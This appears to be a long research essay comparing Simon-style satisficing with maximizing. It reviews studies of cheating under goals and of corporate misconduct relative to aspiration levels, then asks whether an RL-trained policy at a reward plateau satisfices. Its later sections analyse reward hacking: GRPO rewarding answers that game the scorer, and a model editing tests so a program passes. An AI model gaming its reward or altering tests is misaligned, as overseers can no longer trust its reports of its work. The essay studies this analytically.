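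A satisficing agent behaves in the same way if it thinks of actions at random, in proportion to how common they are, and takes the first satisfactory one. This follows from the two definitions when q is the share of actions that are satisfactory. Suppose that 20% of the agent's colleagues shirk, 60% work, 15% work hard and 5% game. With an aspiration level of 1, every action except shirking is satisfactory, so q is 0.8 and the agent games with probability 0.05/0.8, or about 6%. At 1.5, the probability is about 8%. At 2, only gaming is satisfactory, so the agent always games, as a maximizing agent does.

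How much satisficing reduces gaming also depends on how the agent's colleagues behave. If half of them gamed and only 10% shirked, an agent with an aspiration level of 1 would game 56% of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the measure can understate performance. Test results, for example, overstate the performance of a teacher who drills pupils on old tests, and understate that of a teacher who spends the time on something valuable that the tests don't cover. If the measure can be wrong without limit in both directions, only copying the base distribution, not quantilizing it, gives any guarantee.

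A further objection is that a satisficing agent might reach its goal by creating a maximizing one. MIRI raises this about AI systems, but it applies to people too. A sales manager who only wants to meet a quota could hire an aggressive agency on commission and not ask how it gets its results. The agency would keep pursuing sales after the quota was met. Quantilization may avoid this if hiring such an agency is rare enough in the base distribution.

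Even an agent who stops at an aspiration level may stop too late. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where a measure and the goal diverge, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimization. A satisficing agent has a limit, but the aspiration level comes from past pay, colleagues or a target. The agent can't use any of these to locate the point of divergence, so the aspiration level could easily lie beyond it.

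### An aspiration for honesty

An agent may care about things other than pay. Artinger and colleagues note that Simon came to think separate aspiration levels for different goals were more realistic than a single level for overall value. One of those levels could be for honesty. No published contract model appears to include such an agent, so the predictions here are inferences.

Suppose the agent in the effort example wants a payoff of at least 1 and also wants the record to be true. Gaming fails the second test, so the agent never games, regardless of the search order or the size of the bonus.

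A maximizing agent can also care about honesty, but it will give up honesty for enough money. If faking the record feels as bad to the agent as losing 4.5, gaming is worth only 1.1 with a bonus of 8, so the agent works. With any bonus above 10, the agent games because the extra money outweighs the guilt.

The two aspirations conflict if the agent needs a payoff of 2, because no honest action pays that much. The agent then has to refuse the contract, accept a lower payoff or become less honest. Simon's procedure lowers an aspiration level when the search fails but doesn't specify which one, so the agent may lower the honesty aspiration first, which leads to gaming.

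An aspiration for honesty might also allow an occasional lie. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, design agents that aim to keep several expected totals within an acceptable range instead of maximizing any of them. For example, an agent could aim to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. The same method can cap the probability of an undesired event.

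If false reports are the undesired event and the limit is 10%, an agent who needs an average payoff of 2 can reach it within the limit by gaming in one period out of 19 and working in the rest. Dima and colleagues also let an agent reject results that are too high. An agent who wants an average between 1 and 3 couldn't game in every period, since that pays 5.6, but could still game in some.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems never to commit certain acts, no matter how much value the acts might produce. An aspiration for honesty has the same effect while it lasts, but it can fall after a run of disappointing results, so an absolute constraint is stricter. An agent who needed 2 and had an absolute constraint against false reports would have to settle for less pay or turn the contract down.

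## Do people and firms game more when they fall short of an aspiration?

Researchers have often found that people and firms game more when they fall short of an aspiration level, but later experiments have had mixed results. Some firms also break more rules after unusually good years.

A satisficing agent who thinks of honest actions first should game only when honest work would fall short of their aspiration. Other kinds of agent may also game more below some level, for different reasons. The table shows what the models imply when pay has no jump at that level.

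| Explanation | Just below the level | Far below | Above | Stronger pay for results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Games just enough | Games more, or lowers the level | Doesn't game | Games less, until the level adapts |
| Loss aversion | Games more than above the level | Games more than above the level | Games less, unless a fall is coming | Games more |
| Incentive pay alone | Games | Games as much | Games as much | Games more |

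The last row describes the maximizing salesperson on a constant commission, who fakes 20 sales no matter how many real sales they make. Cheating after near misses, like bunching at a bonus threshold, is weak evidence of satisficing if pay jumps at the target.

### Claiming a ninth word

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from sets of seven letters. They told one group to do its best and gave two other groups a goal of nine words per round. The goal was hard, since nine words was the 90th percentile in a pilot with 70 other people. Students in one of the groups with a goal earned $2 each time they reached it, while students in the other two groups received a flat $10.

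Afterward, the students checked their own words with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine or more in each round. Those in the third group started with $14 in an envelope and returned whatever they hadn't earned. The researchers left the room and had the students put their word lists and reports in separate sealed boxes, so cheating looked completely safe. But a final round had used different letters for each student, so the researchers could match each list to a report without knowing whose it was.

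| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Average share of missed rounds overstated | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims after making eight words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

On average, students with a goal overstated their results in 11% of the rounds they missed, compared with 3% for students without one. The goals had no statistically significant effect on how many valid words the students made. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals wasn't significant either.

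False claims were most common after near misses. Students who had made eight words, one short of the goal, claimed nine about 34% of the time if the goal was unpaid and 48% of the time if they were paid for reaching it. Some students lied about some of the rounds they missed and admitted missing others. They had made an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they admitted missing.

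Some of these claims were probably honest mistakes, since a student with eight valid words only has to count one invalid word to get to nine. The do-your-best group had little reason to lie and made false claims in 15% of such cases, which gives a rough idea of how common these mistakes were. Subtracting that rate leaves about 20 percentage points for the unpaid goal and 34 for the paid one. Schweitzer and colleagues also checked how often students reported fewer than nine words when they had made at least nine. Careless students should make both kinds of error, but students with goals overstated more often than they understated, and students without goals didn't.

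The students with a paid goal were clearly not maximizing their earnings. Each could have left with $14, but on average they claimed about $4.70, having earned about $3.40, and about 70% never overstated. However, a maximizing agent who finds big lies more unpleasant than small ones might behave this way, as might a satisficing agent who considers small lies first.

The do-your-best group earned $10 whatever it reported, so the experiment compares people with a goal to people without one, not satisficing agents to maximizing agents who are paid for results. A group paid by the word would have had a reason to overstate in every round and might have cheated more than either group with a goal.

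It is also unclear whether the students adopted nine words as their own aspiration level. The researchers asked those with goals how committed they were. More committed students made more valid words, but the students who overstated were no more committed than those who didn't. If students cheated because they cared about the goal, one would expect some difference in commitment.

### Later experiments

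Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment of this kind. The 101 participants worked on a search task for five rounds, with either instructions to do their best, a constant high goal, or a rising goal. Keith did not find the expected effects on unethical behavior. However, participants considered the rising goal less fair and were less committed to it, especially in later rounds.

This is fairly weak evidence against an effect, because an experiment with about 34 people in each condition has only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference as large as 10.5% versus 30.2% of people cheating.

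In *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating* (2017, last revised June 2026), Chao and Larkin separated three features that goal systems often combine: a target, a comparison with other people, and higher pay for additional output. They found that a target alone produced minimal cheating, but adding either of the other two increased cheating substantially.

The effect of comparison fits models in which an agent's aspiration level depends partly on other people's results. A target set by an experimenter may not matter much until people have some reason to be dissatisfied with falling short of it. Ordinary incentives explain the effect of higher pay more easily than aspirations do.

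Fritz, González Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of performance goals and evaluation standard on cheating*, studied a different kind of goal, appearing competent. After a pilot with 146 students, they ran a laboratory experiment with 238 students and an online one with 253. Some participants believed the researchers would judge only their answers, while others believed their reasoning would count too. The researchers recorded whether participants claimed to have solved impossible anagrams or looked up answers to knowledge questions.

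An earlier laboratory study had found the most cheating when students wanted to appear competent and only answers counted. In the new experiments, the effects were inconsistent and depended on the type of cheating and the setting. The students had no numerical target, so we can learn little about near misses from these results. The pilot does show that cheating is hard to measure, since about 15% of participants reported finding more differences between two pictures than they had, but only 2% admitted doing so on purpose.

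Research on dishonesty also has a wider reliability problem. Bartoš (2024), in *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, collected 286 test results from 99 articles published before 2019, all of which used at least one of four standard tasks, such as reporting die rolls. About 69% of the results were statistically significant, but Bartoš estimated that only about 8% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, would be. An estimated 38% of the significant studies would replicate if repeated exactly (95% confidence interval 26% to 49%). Bartoš stresses that the analysis doesn't show whether any particular article is sound.

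Bartoš suggests putting more trust in results from large samples or with very small p-values, such as those below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) Schweitzer and colleagues' finding that students lied mostly about near misses meets this standard, with a p-value below 0.001, though honest miscounting explains part of it. Their evidence that an unpaid goal increases false claims is much weaker, with a p-value of 0.041 on a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, which most researchers would not call significant. Together with Chao and Larkin's results, this makes it doubtful that an unpaid goal leads to much cheating.

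### Measuring a firm's aspiration level

Schweitzer and colleagues cite the retailer Sears, which set difficult goals for the service advisers in its car repair shops in the early 1990s. California regulators found that the shops had done unnecessary repairs 90% of the time. Sears's chairman admitted that the company's goal setting had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur".

A single case can't show how often this happens, so management researchers have compared large numbers of firms. They mostly start from Cyert and March's theory, in which a firm that falls below its aspiration level searches for ways to get back to it. Some of those ways may be illegal.

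Researchers usually don't know what a firm's managers aspire to, so they infer it from return on assets, which is annual profit divided by the value of what the firm owns. They typically use the average return in the firm's industry, called the social aspiration level, and the firm's own earlier return, called the historical aspiration level. If a firm earns 4% on its assets this year, after 3% last year, in an industry that averages 7%, it is 3 points below its social level and 1 point above its historical level.

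To let misconduct respond differently on each side, researchers split the gap between the return r and the level A into two variables:

shortfall = min(r − A, 0) and surplus = max(r − A, 0)

A statistical model can then estimate a separate slope for each.

The choice of level matters because a firm is often above one and below the other. Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, found this in 36% of 187 cases in which British manufacturers broke safety or environmental rules. Researchers also define the historical level differently, with Wiengarten and colleagues using the average of two earlier years and others using only the previous year.

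Studies also differ in what they count as misconduct. Falsifying accounts is gaming in the strict sense, since it raises only measured profit. Bribes and skipped safety measures can raise real profits while harming other people, which some shareholders might even want. Studies of bribery and safety violations are evidence about what firms do under pressure, but only indirect evidence about gaming.

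### Firms that fall short

In a 2005 conference paper, *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance*, Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley studied 435 companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors or fraud. The companies had announced the corrections between January 1997 and June 2002. Harris and Bromiley compared them with 435 others of similar size in the same industries.

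The further a company's return fell below the industry average, the more likely it was to misstate its accounts. Harris and Bromiley estimate that a company 50 points below the average had a more than 40% chance of doing so within five years. Few companies do that badly, but their estimates imply that even a more ordinary shortfall of 10 points made the odds about 1.7 times as high as for a company at the average.

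The size of a company's shortfall from its own past performance made no significant difference. But the probability dropped from 8.8% for companies just below their previous year's return to 5.9% for those just above it, as one would expect if managers regard last year's return as the least they can accept. No such drop occurred at the industry average. *Incentives to Cheat* (Harris and Bromiley, 2007) also reports more misstatement among companies that perform poorly relative to their aspirations.

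In *Deviant Versus Aspirational Risk Taking*, Xu, Zhou and Du (2019) asked whether firms respond to failure and success with different kinds of risk. Deviant risks are illegal or unethical, such as bribery. Aspirational risks are investments in the firm's future, such as research and development. The study used 9,633 yearly observations of 2,224 Chinese listed companies between 2007 and 2013.

Xu and colleagues estimated bribery by Chinese companies from their disclosed spending on entertainment and travel, which managers can use to hide bribes. They calculated how much a firm would normally spend, given its sales, assets, marketing, capital intensity and executive pay, and treated the rest as bribery. This measure is rough, because a struggling firm may also take more clients out to dinner. But firms do seem to have found the figures embarrassing. One large railway builder reported 800 million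 yuan of this spending in 2013 and none in 2014, after the government had begun a campaign against corruption.

Estimated bribery was about 25% lower for a firm 8 points below the industry average than for one 14 points below it. Above the average, performance had no significant effect on bribery. Research spending did not vary with the size of a shortfall, but it was nearly 10% higher for firms 10 points above the average than for those 6 points above it.

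This pattern is the closest match to satisficing in the research on firms, since only dissatisfied firms look for a quick fix. The quick fix also has to be available. The same 6-point improvement went with a 45% drop in bribery in provinces with weak legal institutions, but shortfalls and bribery were unrelated where those institutions were strong. A maximizing firm would also bribe less where the law is stricter, but it isn't obvious why its bribery should respond to performance only below the industry average.

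Very large shortfalls may make gaming less likely. Gao, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *Too bad to fear, too good to dare?*, studied listed Chinese manufacturers and found that as performance falls further below the aspiration level, misconduct becomes more likely and then less likely. Similarly, the executive in Degeorge and colleagues' model covers small shortfalls and gives up on large ones. A satisficing agent might also lower its aspiration level when it can't think of a way to reach the old one. In Harris and Bromiley's data, though, the worst performers in each industry were the most likely to misstate their accounts, with an estimated probability of 45% over five years.

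### Firms that do well

Mishina, Dykes and colleagues (2010), in *Why "good" firms do bad things*, found that large American manufacturers were more likely to act illegally the further they exceeded either their internal aspirations or outsiders' expectations. This suggests that misconduct is not only a response to falling short. The effect of beating outsiders' expectations was stronger for prominent firms, meaning those on *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies. The sample included 194 firms and almost 500 illegal incidents between 1990 and 1999, according to *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, a summary of the research in strategy+business.

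Wiengarten and colleagues found more misconduct among firms further from their aspiration level, whether above or below it. They matched each private British manufacturer convicted of breaking safety or environmental rules with a similar one that had not been. For firms below the industry average, each further drop of 0.1 points in the return on assets made a breach about 1.0% more likely. For firms above it, each further rise of 0.1 points made a breach about 1.3% more likely. When firms were compared with their own past performance instead, the figures were about 1.0% and 0.7%. Breaches were rare, at about 2.5% of firms in a year.

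Harris and Bromiley were surprised to find something similar for misstated accounts. A company whose return had risen 40 points in a year had a more than 35% chance of misstating its accounts within five years. By their estimates, a company has to beat its previous year by more than about 10 points before it is more likely to misstate its accounts than one that fell just short. Gao and colleagues likewise found that as performance rises above the aspiration level, misconduct becomes less likely at first and then more likely.

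A U-shaped curve like this may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because a straight line fitted to it can slope up, slope down or be flat, depending on how many firms in the sample did extremely well. *Wrongdoing in Publicly Listed Family- and Nonfamily-Owned Firms*, which covers 1,900 American companies from 1999 to 2016, reports less wrongdoing among firms that exceed their aspirations.

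Adaptive aspirations are one reason success could lead to misconduct. Suppose a firm that aspires to a 5% return has a lucky year and earns 15%. If it gives equal weight to the old level and the latest result, it now aspires to 10%. A researcher who compares this year with last year sees a firm 10 points above its aspiration level. But if the managers expect to earn 5% again next year, they foresee a 5-point shortfall. Harris and Bromiley suspect that managers in their data were responding to this kind of expected shortfall, which the standard measures miss.

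Loss aversion gives a similar account, in which managers take risks to avoid losing what they have just gained. According to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, Mishina and colleagues argue that positive results raise aspirations, but no firm can keep improving at the same rate, so eventually even a very good result feels like a loss.

Another possibility is hubris. Managers who have done well may come to think they won't get caught. They could then be maximizing agents who underestimate the probability of getting caught, and explaining their behavior would not require an aspiration level.

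Wiengarten and colleagues tried to separate hubris from loss aversion by looking at slack, such as spare production capacity or inventory. A firm that fears a worse year can use its slack instead of breaking rules, so if successful firms break rules only when they have no slack, loss aversion is the more likely explanation. Slack generally didn't prevent breaches, especially among firms that were doing well, which suggests hubris. Loss aversion is still possible, since managers may not see spare capacity as a way to avoid a bad year.

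The results may also partly reflect who gets caught. In Britain, the safety regulator issued 11,522 enforcement notices in 2017–18, but courts convicted only 493 firms. Investigations often follow serious accidents, and a busy, successful factory may have more of them. A further problem with misstated accounts is that if a company began inflating its profits earlier than the records show, part of its apparent success was fake.

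### When the shortfall lasts

Zhao and Xiao (2024), in *A matter of time*, studied 2,662 Chinese listed companies from 2007 to 2018 and found that the longer a firm had been below its aspiration level, the more likely it was to commit misconduct. Their statistical method modeled committing misconduct separately from getting caught.

In a simple model of adaptive aspirations, the pressure to cheat after a lasting drop in performance should fade as the aspiration adjusts and the shortfall shrinks. Suppose each year's aspiration is the average of the previous year's aspiration and result. If a firm aspires to a 10% return and its return drops from 10% to 4% and stays there, it falls short by 6 percentage points in the first year, 3 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

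Two explanations could reconcile this with satisficing. First, the aspiration level may not fall, because competitors' results or outsiders' expectations hold it up. The effect of duration was stronger for firms followed by more financial analysts and weaker for firms with more state ownership, which give profit less priority. Second, firms may try honest remedies first and turn to misconduct only after those fail, as a satisficing agent would if honest actions came first in its search order. However, a maximizing manager whose risk of being fired rises with each bad year would also have a growing reason to cheat.

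### Pay, jobs and family names

The evidence on executive pay fits incentives better than satisficing. In Harris and Bromiley's data, the probability of misstated accounts more than doubled as stock options went from none to all of the chief executive's pay. It stayed low until options exceeded 76% of pay, as they did at about a third of the companies, and was 21% over five years in the highest category.

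An option lets its owner buy shares at a set price, so it pays nothing unless the share price rises above that. Options could still tempt a satisficing executive to misstate results if honest results would leave the options worthless. Bonuses had no significant effect on misstatement, perhaps because they were much smaller, averaging $350,000 compared with about $5.7 million for option grants. Companies that pay mostly in options may differ from others in ways that make misstatement more likely, so the figures don't prove that the options caused it.

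Poor performance relative to the industry predicted misstatement even after Harris and Bromiley took pay into account. That is evidence against an explanation based on pay alone, but it doesn't show that executives satisfice. Boards may fire executives whose firms stay far below the industry average, which would give even a maximizing executive a reason to hide a shortfall.

Firms that care about something besides profit can react to failure in the opposite way. *Wrongdoing in Publicly Listed Family- and Nonfamily-Owned Firms* reports that falling below aspirations goes with more wrongdoing in ordinary companies and less in family-owned ones. The paper's explanation is that families also want to keep control of the firm and protect their name. An official penalty, which averaged about $11 million in the sample, would endanger both. These families resemble the agent with separate aspiration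 levels for pay and honesty, except that they protect their reputation, which undetected wrongdoing does not harm.

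## Is a trained policy at a reward plateau a satisficing agent?

A policy at a reward plateau is usually not a satisficing agent, and its reward has stopped rising for some reason other than reaching an aspiration level. Management researchers have to infer a firm's aspiration level, but anyone with a model's training code can look for one directly. The code contains a number, the baseline, that moves with results much as an adaptive aspiration does, but it is not a threshold above which a result counts as good enough.

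### How training changes a policy

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal of such training much as contract theorists define a maximizing agent's: to choose the policy with the highest expected total reward. Policy-gradient methods work toward this goal by small adjustments. One that is common for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for training models on math. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, goes through it step by step:

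1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight or sixteen. The answers differ because the policy picks each word partly at random.
2. A scoring program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, which is the baseline, from each reward. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage.
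4. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the policy, so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A limit of about 20% on the change in each word's probability keeps one batch from having too much influence.
5. The adjusted policy writes the next batch of answers.

In symbols, answer i with reward r_i has the advantage

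A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation),

and it moves the weights θ in proportion to A_i × ∇ log π(answer i). Here π is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make it more likely. A negative advantage moves them the opposite way.

Older methods take the baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. GRPO instead compares answers to the same question, which saves the memory a second network would need and cancels out the effect of the question's difficulty.

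### Eight answers to one question

With a pass-or-fail reward, the advantages depend only on how many of the eight answers pass.

| Answers that pass | Baseline | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

These values follow from the formula in *Goldilocks RL* (2026), (r − p)/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers that pass. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently and get +0.35 and −2.47 for seven passes.)

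If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If only one passes, it gets a large advantage of +2.65. The scoring program doesn't detect how an answer passed, so one that games the program gets the same advantage as an excellent solution would, and the seven answers that failed without gaming it become less likely. If all eight pass and one of them did so by gaming, training neither encourages nor discourages the gaming.

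Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly all the answers get right or nearly all get wrong. Without the division, the only pass in a group of eight would get +0.875, 1.75 times as much as a pass in an evenly split group. With the division, it gets 2.65 times as much.

When a group has only two distinct scores, the division also makes the size of the difference between them irrelevant. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1. If the reward can take any value between 0 and 1, and seven answers score 0.90 while one scores 0.91, the better answer gets +2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to pass under a pass/fail reward. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.9 would have found all eight answers satisfactory.

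### The baseline as an aspiration level

A baseline resembles an aspiration level in that both divide results into good and bad, and both rise as results improve. Lambert lists a moving average of past rewards among the simplest baselines, and a common way to compute that average is the updating rule for adaptive aspirations, with the reward in place of the payoff. GRPO calculates its baseline afresh for each group, without using past rewards, so the baseline rises only because the policy's answers get better. In very large groups, according to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), it approaches the policy's expected reward.

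In *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Weaver and Tao (2001) note that a baseline is also called a "reference reward". They show that the long-term average reward is the constant baseline that makes training least noisy in the limiting case where the estimates are unbiased.

A low baseline can make a policy settle early, as a low aspiration level does. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained policies to choose among three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policies initially chose the best option less than 1% of the time. With a low baseline, almost any reward counted as good, so whichever option a policy tried became more likely, and some of the 15 runs got stuck on the option worth 0.7. With a higher baseline that was equally noisy, every run ended at the best option. In a simpler test with rewards of 1 and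 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended at the option worth 0, depending on the size of the training steps. Both tests used a variant of policy gradient called natural policy gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that ordinary policy gradient converges to the better option in the simpler test.

The comparison does not hold on average because, as Lambert shows, subtracting the same baseline from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out. The expected update therefore depends only on the differences between the answers' rewards, and the baseline mainly makes the updates less noisy.

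Three comparisons show how much this matters.

A flat fee can make a satisficing agent search again. If a scoring program deducts 1 from every reward, GRPO's baseline also falls by 1, so the advantages don't change. An adaptive aspiration takes several periods to adjust to a permanent fee, while GRPO's baseline adjusts within the same batch.

Another comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which reports an experiment with science questions that replaced the group average with a fixed baseline of 0 or 1. If the baseline worked as an aspiration level, a baseline of 0 would make even wrong answers satisfactory, and the policy would have no reason to improve. In fact, both versions reached about the same accuracy as standard GRPO and leveled off in a similar way. (An earlier study of math questions had found an advantage for the baseline of 1, which learns only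 from wrong answers.)

When a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the learner in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* keeps betting on tails some of the time. In policy-gradient training, the expected update always favors heads, by an amount proportional to 0.4 × p(1 − p), where p is the current probability of betting on heads. With small enough steps, the policy ends up betting on heads almost every time. Both learners compare results with a reference level that changes over time, but only the policy-gradient learner approaches the highest average reward.

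Parts of this comparison have been published. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, study players who repeat an action if its payoff exceeds an adaptive aspiration level. They note that payoff minus aspiration resembles the signal of dopamine neurons, which represents the difference between the reward received and the reward expected from experience, and they call their model "at least loosely connected" to that evidence. Beggs, in *Reference points and learning*, relates learning models like those in machine learning to preferences with reference points that move with experience. But nobody appears to have described GRPO's baseline as an aspiration level in print, so that step is an inference from the two formulas.

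### Why the reward stops rising

A reward plateau is as ambiguous as the courier's decision to go home after earning $160, and it has at least four common causes.

**The reward is at its ceiling.** If every answer passes, they all get the same reward, so all the advantages are zero. This is like the case of the courier whose commission stops at $160.

Reward can plateau because the policy no longer produces any better behavior, and training can only strengthen what the policy already does occasionally. In Verma's first serious run, the task was so hard that the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for all 156 steps. A plateau therefore does not by itself show that the policy is satisfied.

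Exploration can also run out later, as a policy becomes more predictable. A strategy that turns up once in 10,000 answers has only about a 55% chance of appearing in 1,000 groups of eight answers. If it appears and the answer using it scores higher than the other seven in its group, that answer gets a large advantage, and the plateau may end.

**The gradient is close to zero.** *Goldilocks RL* shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, the size of the average update contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of answers that pass. This factor is 0.5 when half the answers pass and about 0.1 when 1% or 99% pass.

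When the gradient is small, a policy can be changing even though its average reward looks flat. In the effort example with gaming, working was worth 1.8 and gaming 5.6. Suppose a simple policy chooses only between these two and games 1% of the time. If training follows the exact gradient in small steps, without dividing by the standard deviation, the share of gaming p grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². Going from 1% to 2% gaming then takes nearly half the time needed to reach 50%. Meanwhile, the average reward rises only from 1.84 to 1.88, which would look flat on most charts. By contrast, a satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 1 that had settled on working would keep working.

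To keep a policy near the model it started as, engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from that model's. If the reward is pass or fail, the penalty has weight β, and rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of passing by e^(1/β). For example, if the starting model passes 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the best policy passes about 65% of the time. Raising the pass rate further would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward.

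Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a similar result for GRPO. The probability of success converges to a fixed point that is always higher than the starting model's success rate and depends on both that rate and the strength of the penalty. A policy at this point resembles the tired courier. It stops short of the highest reward because training maximizes the reward minus this penalty. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out, so this cause has become less common.

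### A plateau in practice

Verma's main example of a plateau comes from a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching for information. The only reward was for a correct final answer. The reward rose until around step 2,000 and then stayed flat, and the model performed worse than Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent.

Verma gives two main reasons. The reward depended only on whether an answer was right, not on how the policy searched, so training reinforced the habits the model already had, including answering from memory. The model also got most questions reliably right or reliably wrong, so few groups contained both right and wrong answers to learn from.

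Verma restored some of the signal by giving partial credit for partly correct answers, no longer dividing by the standard deviation, and replacing unanimous groups with new ones. The reward rose somewhat, but the model still often answered from memory, because better guessing also earned partial credit.

Two simpler changes helped more. The model had been running out of turns on questions that needed several searches, and allowing it four turns raised accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. Verma also rewrote the description of the search tool and continued training from step 2,000 to step 2,650. Accuracy on separate test questions improved considerably while the training reward barely changed, so a flat reward curve doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing.

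In another run, a much larger model was learning competition math, and 70% of the steps had zero reward and produced no learning. Verma almost canceled the run. The model was failing whole groups of hard questions, but it improved steadily on the steps where some answers passed.

These are one practitioner's runs on a small budget, and the causes could not be fully separated. Still, the repairs worked by changing the information in the reward or removing an obstacle in the task, not by raising the policy's aspiration level.

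### Comparing the two point by point

| | Satisficing agent | Policy at a reward plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold? | Yes, the aspiration level | No, only a baseline that separates better from worse |
| Who holds it? | The agent | The training program holds the baseline |
| What ends the search? | Finding a satisfactory action | Engineers end the training, though learning may fade earlier |
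| What restarts it? | Results below the aspiration level | A rare better answer, new tasks or a new reward |

Some learning programs have a threshold, but designers have to build it in. *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation* (2024) uses one to model human players, and describes its learners as trying to meet their aspirations rather than to optimize the reward. The learner in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024) starts from a target for the total reward. It explores more randomly the further its aspiration level is above the highest estimated action value, and stops exploring once that value exceeds the aspiration level. Even then, it takes the action with the highest estimated value, whereas Simon's agent would take the first satisfactory one.

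Building a threshold into a learner can be difficult. *Aspiration-Based Q-Learning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a learner that does not maximize when a setting, λ, is below 1. According to the post, such a learner could still come close enough to maximizing to try to exploit its reward, so the post then describes a design in which the programmer specifies the total reward the learner should aim for.

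*MDP-GRPO* (2026) adds a goal to GRPO for almost the opposite purpose: to keep the policy learning when all the answers in a group score nearly the same and ordinary GRPO would have little to learn from. It calculates a "goal-aware" advantage alongside the usual one to keep training stable in these cases.

The second row of the table matters after training. A satisficing agent keeps its aspiration level from one job to the next, but GRPO's baseline exists only while the program compares a group of answers and isn't stored in the model's weights.

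A satisficing agent stops examining actions once it is satisfied, whereas training at a reward plateau continues the search without raising the reward. The training program still draws eight answers to every question and makes any answer that scores above its group's average more likely. If gaming the reward scores higher than honest work, the policy can therefore discover it long after the reward has leveled off. Experiments are needed to determine how often that happens.

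People fit the last row less consistently than the theory suggests. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* cites a review in which only a little more than half of the studies of firms supported the idea that falling short of an aspiration triggers search. In the paper's own laboratory experiments, people with a high aspiration level explored less than people with a moderate one.

This is because a high aspiration level can make the best option easier to recognize. Suppose one option pays between 0.5 and 1.5 and another between 0 and 1, with all amounts in each range equally likely. Someone who aspires to 1 succeeds half the time with the first option and never with the second. Someone who aspires to 0.75 succeeds 75% of the time with the first and 25% with the second, so the better option is harder to recognize and they keep trying both. Raising a person's aspiration level therefore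 may not restart their search either.

### The finished model

Everything so far concerns training. After deployment, a model's weights usually stay fixed and nothing calculates advantages, but the model may still pursue a target given in its instructions.

For example, a user might ask a model to book a hotel for less than $150 a night. If the model checks hotels one at a time and books the first that qualifies, it follows Simon's procedure. The user supplied the aspiration level, and training shaped the search order. If the user asked for the cheapest hotel in town instead, the same model might compare them all. Its weights are the same in both cases, so a reward plateau in training can't explain the difference.

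Training that maximizes reward can also produce a model that stops searching once it finds a good enough option. If the reward is 1 for booking any hotel under $150, minus a small penalty for each hotel checked, the highest-scoring policy is to book the first one that qualifies. The optimal searcher in economics likewise maximizes by stopping early.

The conditions under which a satisficing agent avoids gaming therefore seem to apply more to the finished model and its instructions than to the plateau. Suppose a user tells a model to make a program pass all its tests. A model that stops at the first success will do honest work if it can fix the program and tries that before editing the tests. Training affects both conditions, because it determines what the model can do and what it tends to try first. If the policy reached its plateau by editing tests, the finished model will probably try that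 first.

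## Do trained models game less once their reward levels off?

Trained models don't reliably game less once their reward levels off. In some experiments, some models started gaming at about that point, while other models never gamed at all, even with an easy way to cheat. To interpret these results, we need to separate the training reward, which the scoring program gives, from true performance, which is how well the model does what its developers want. Either can level off while the other is still changing.

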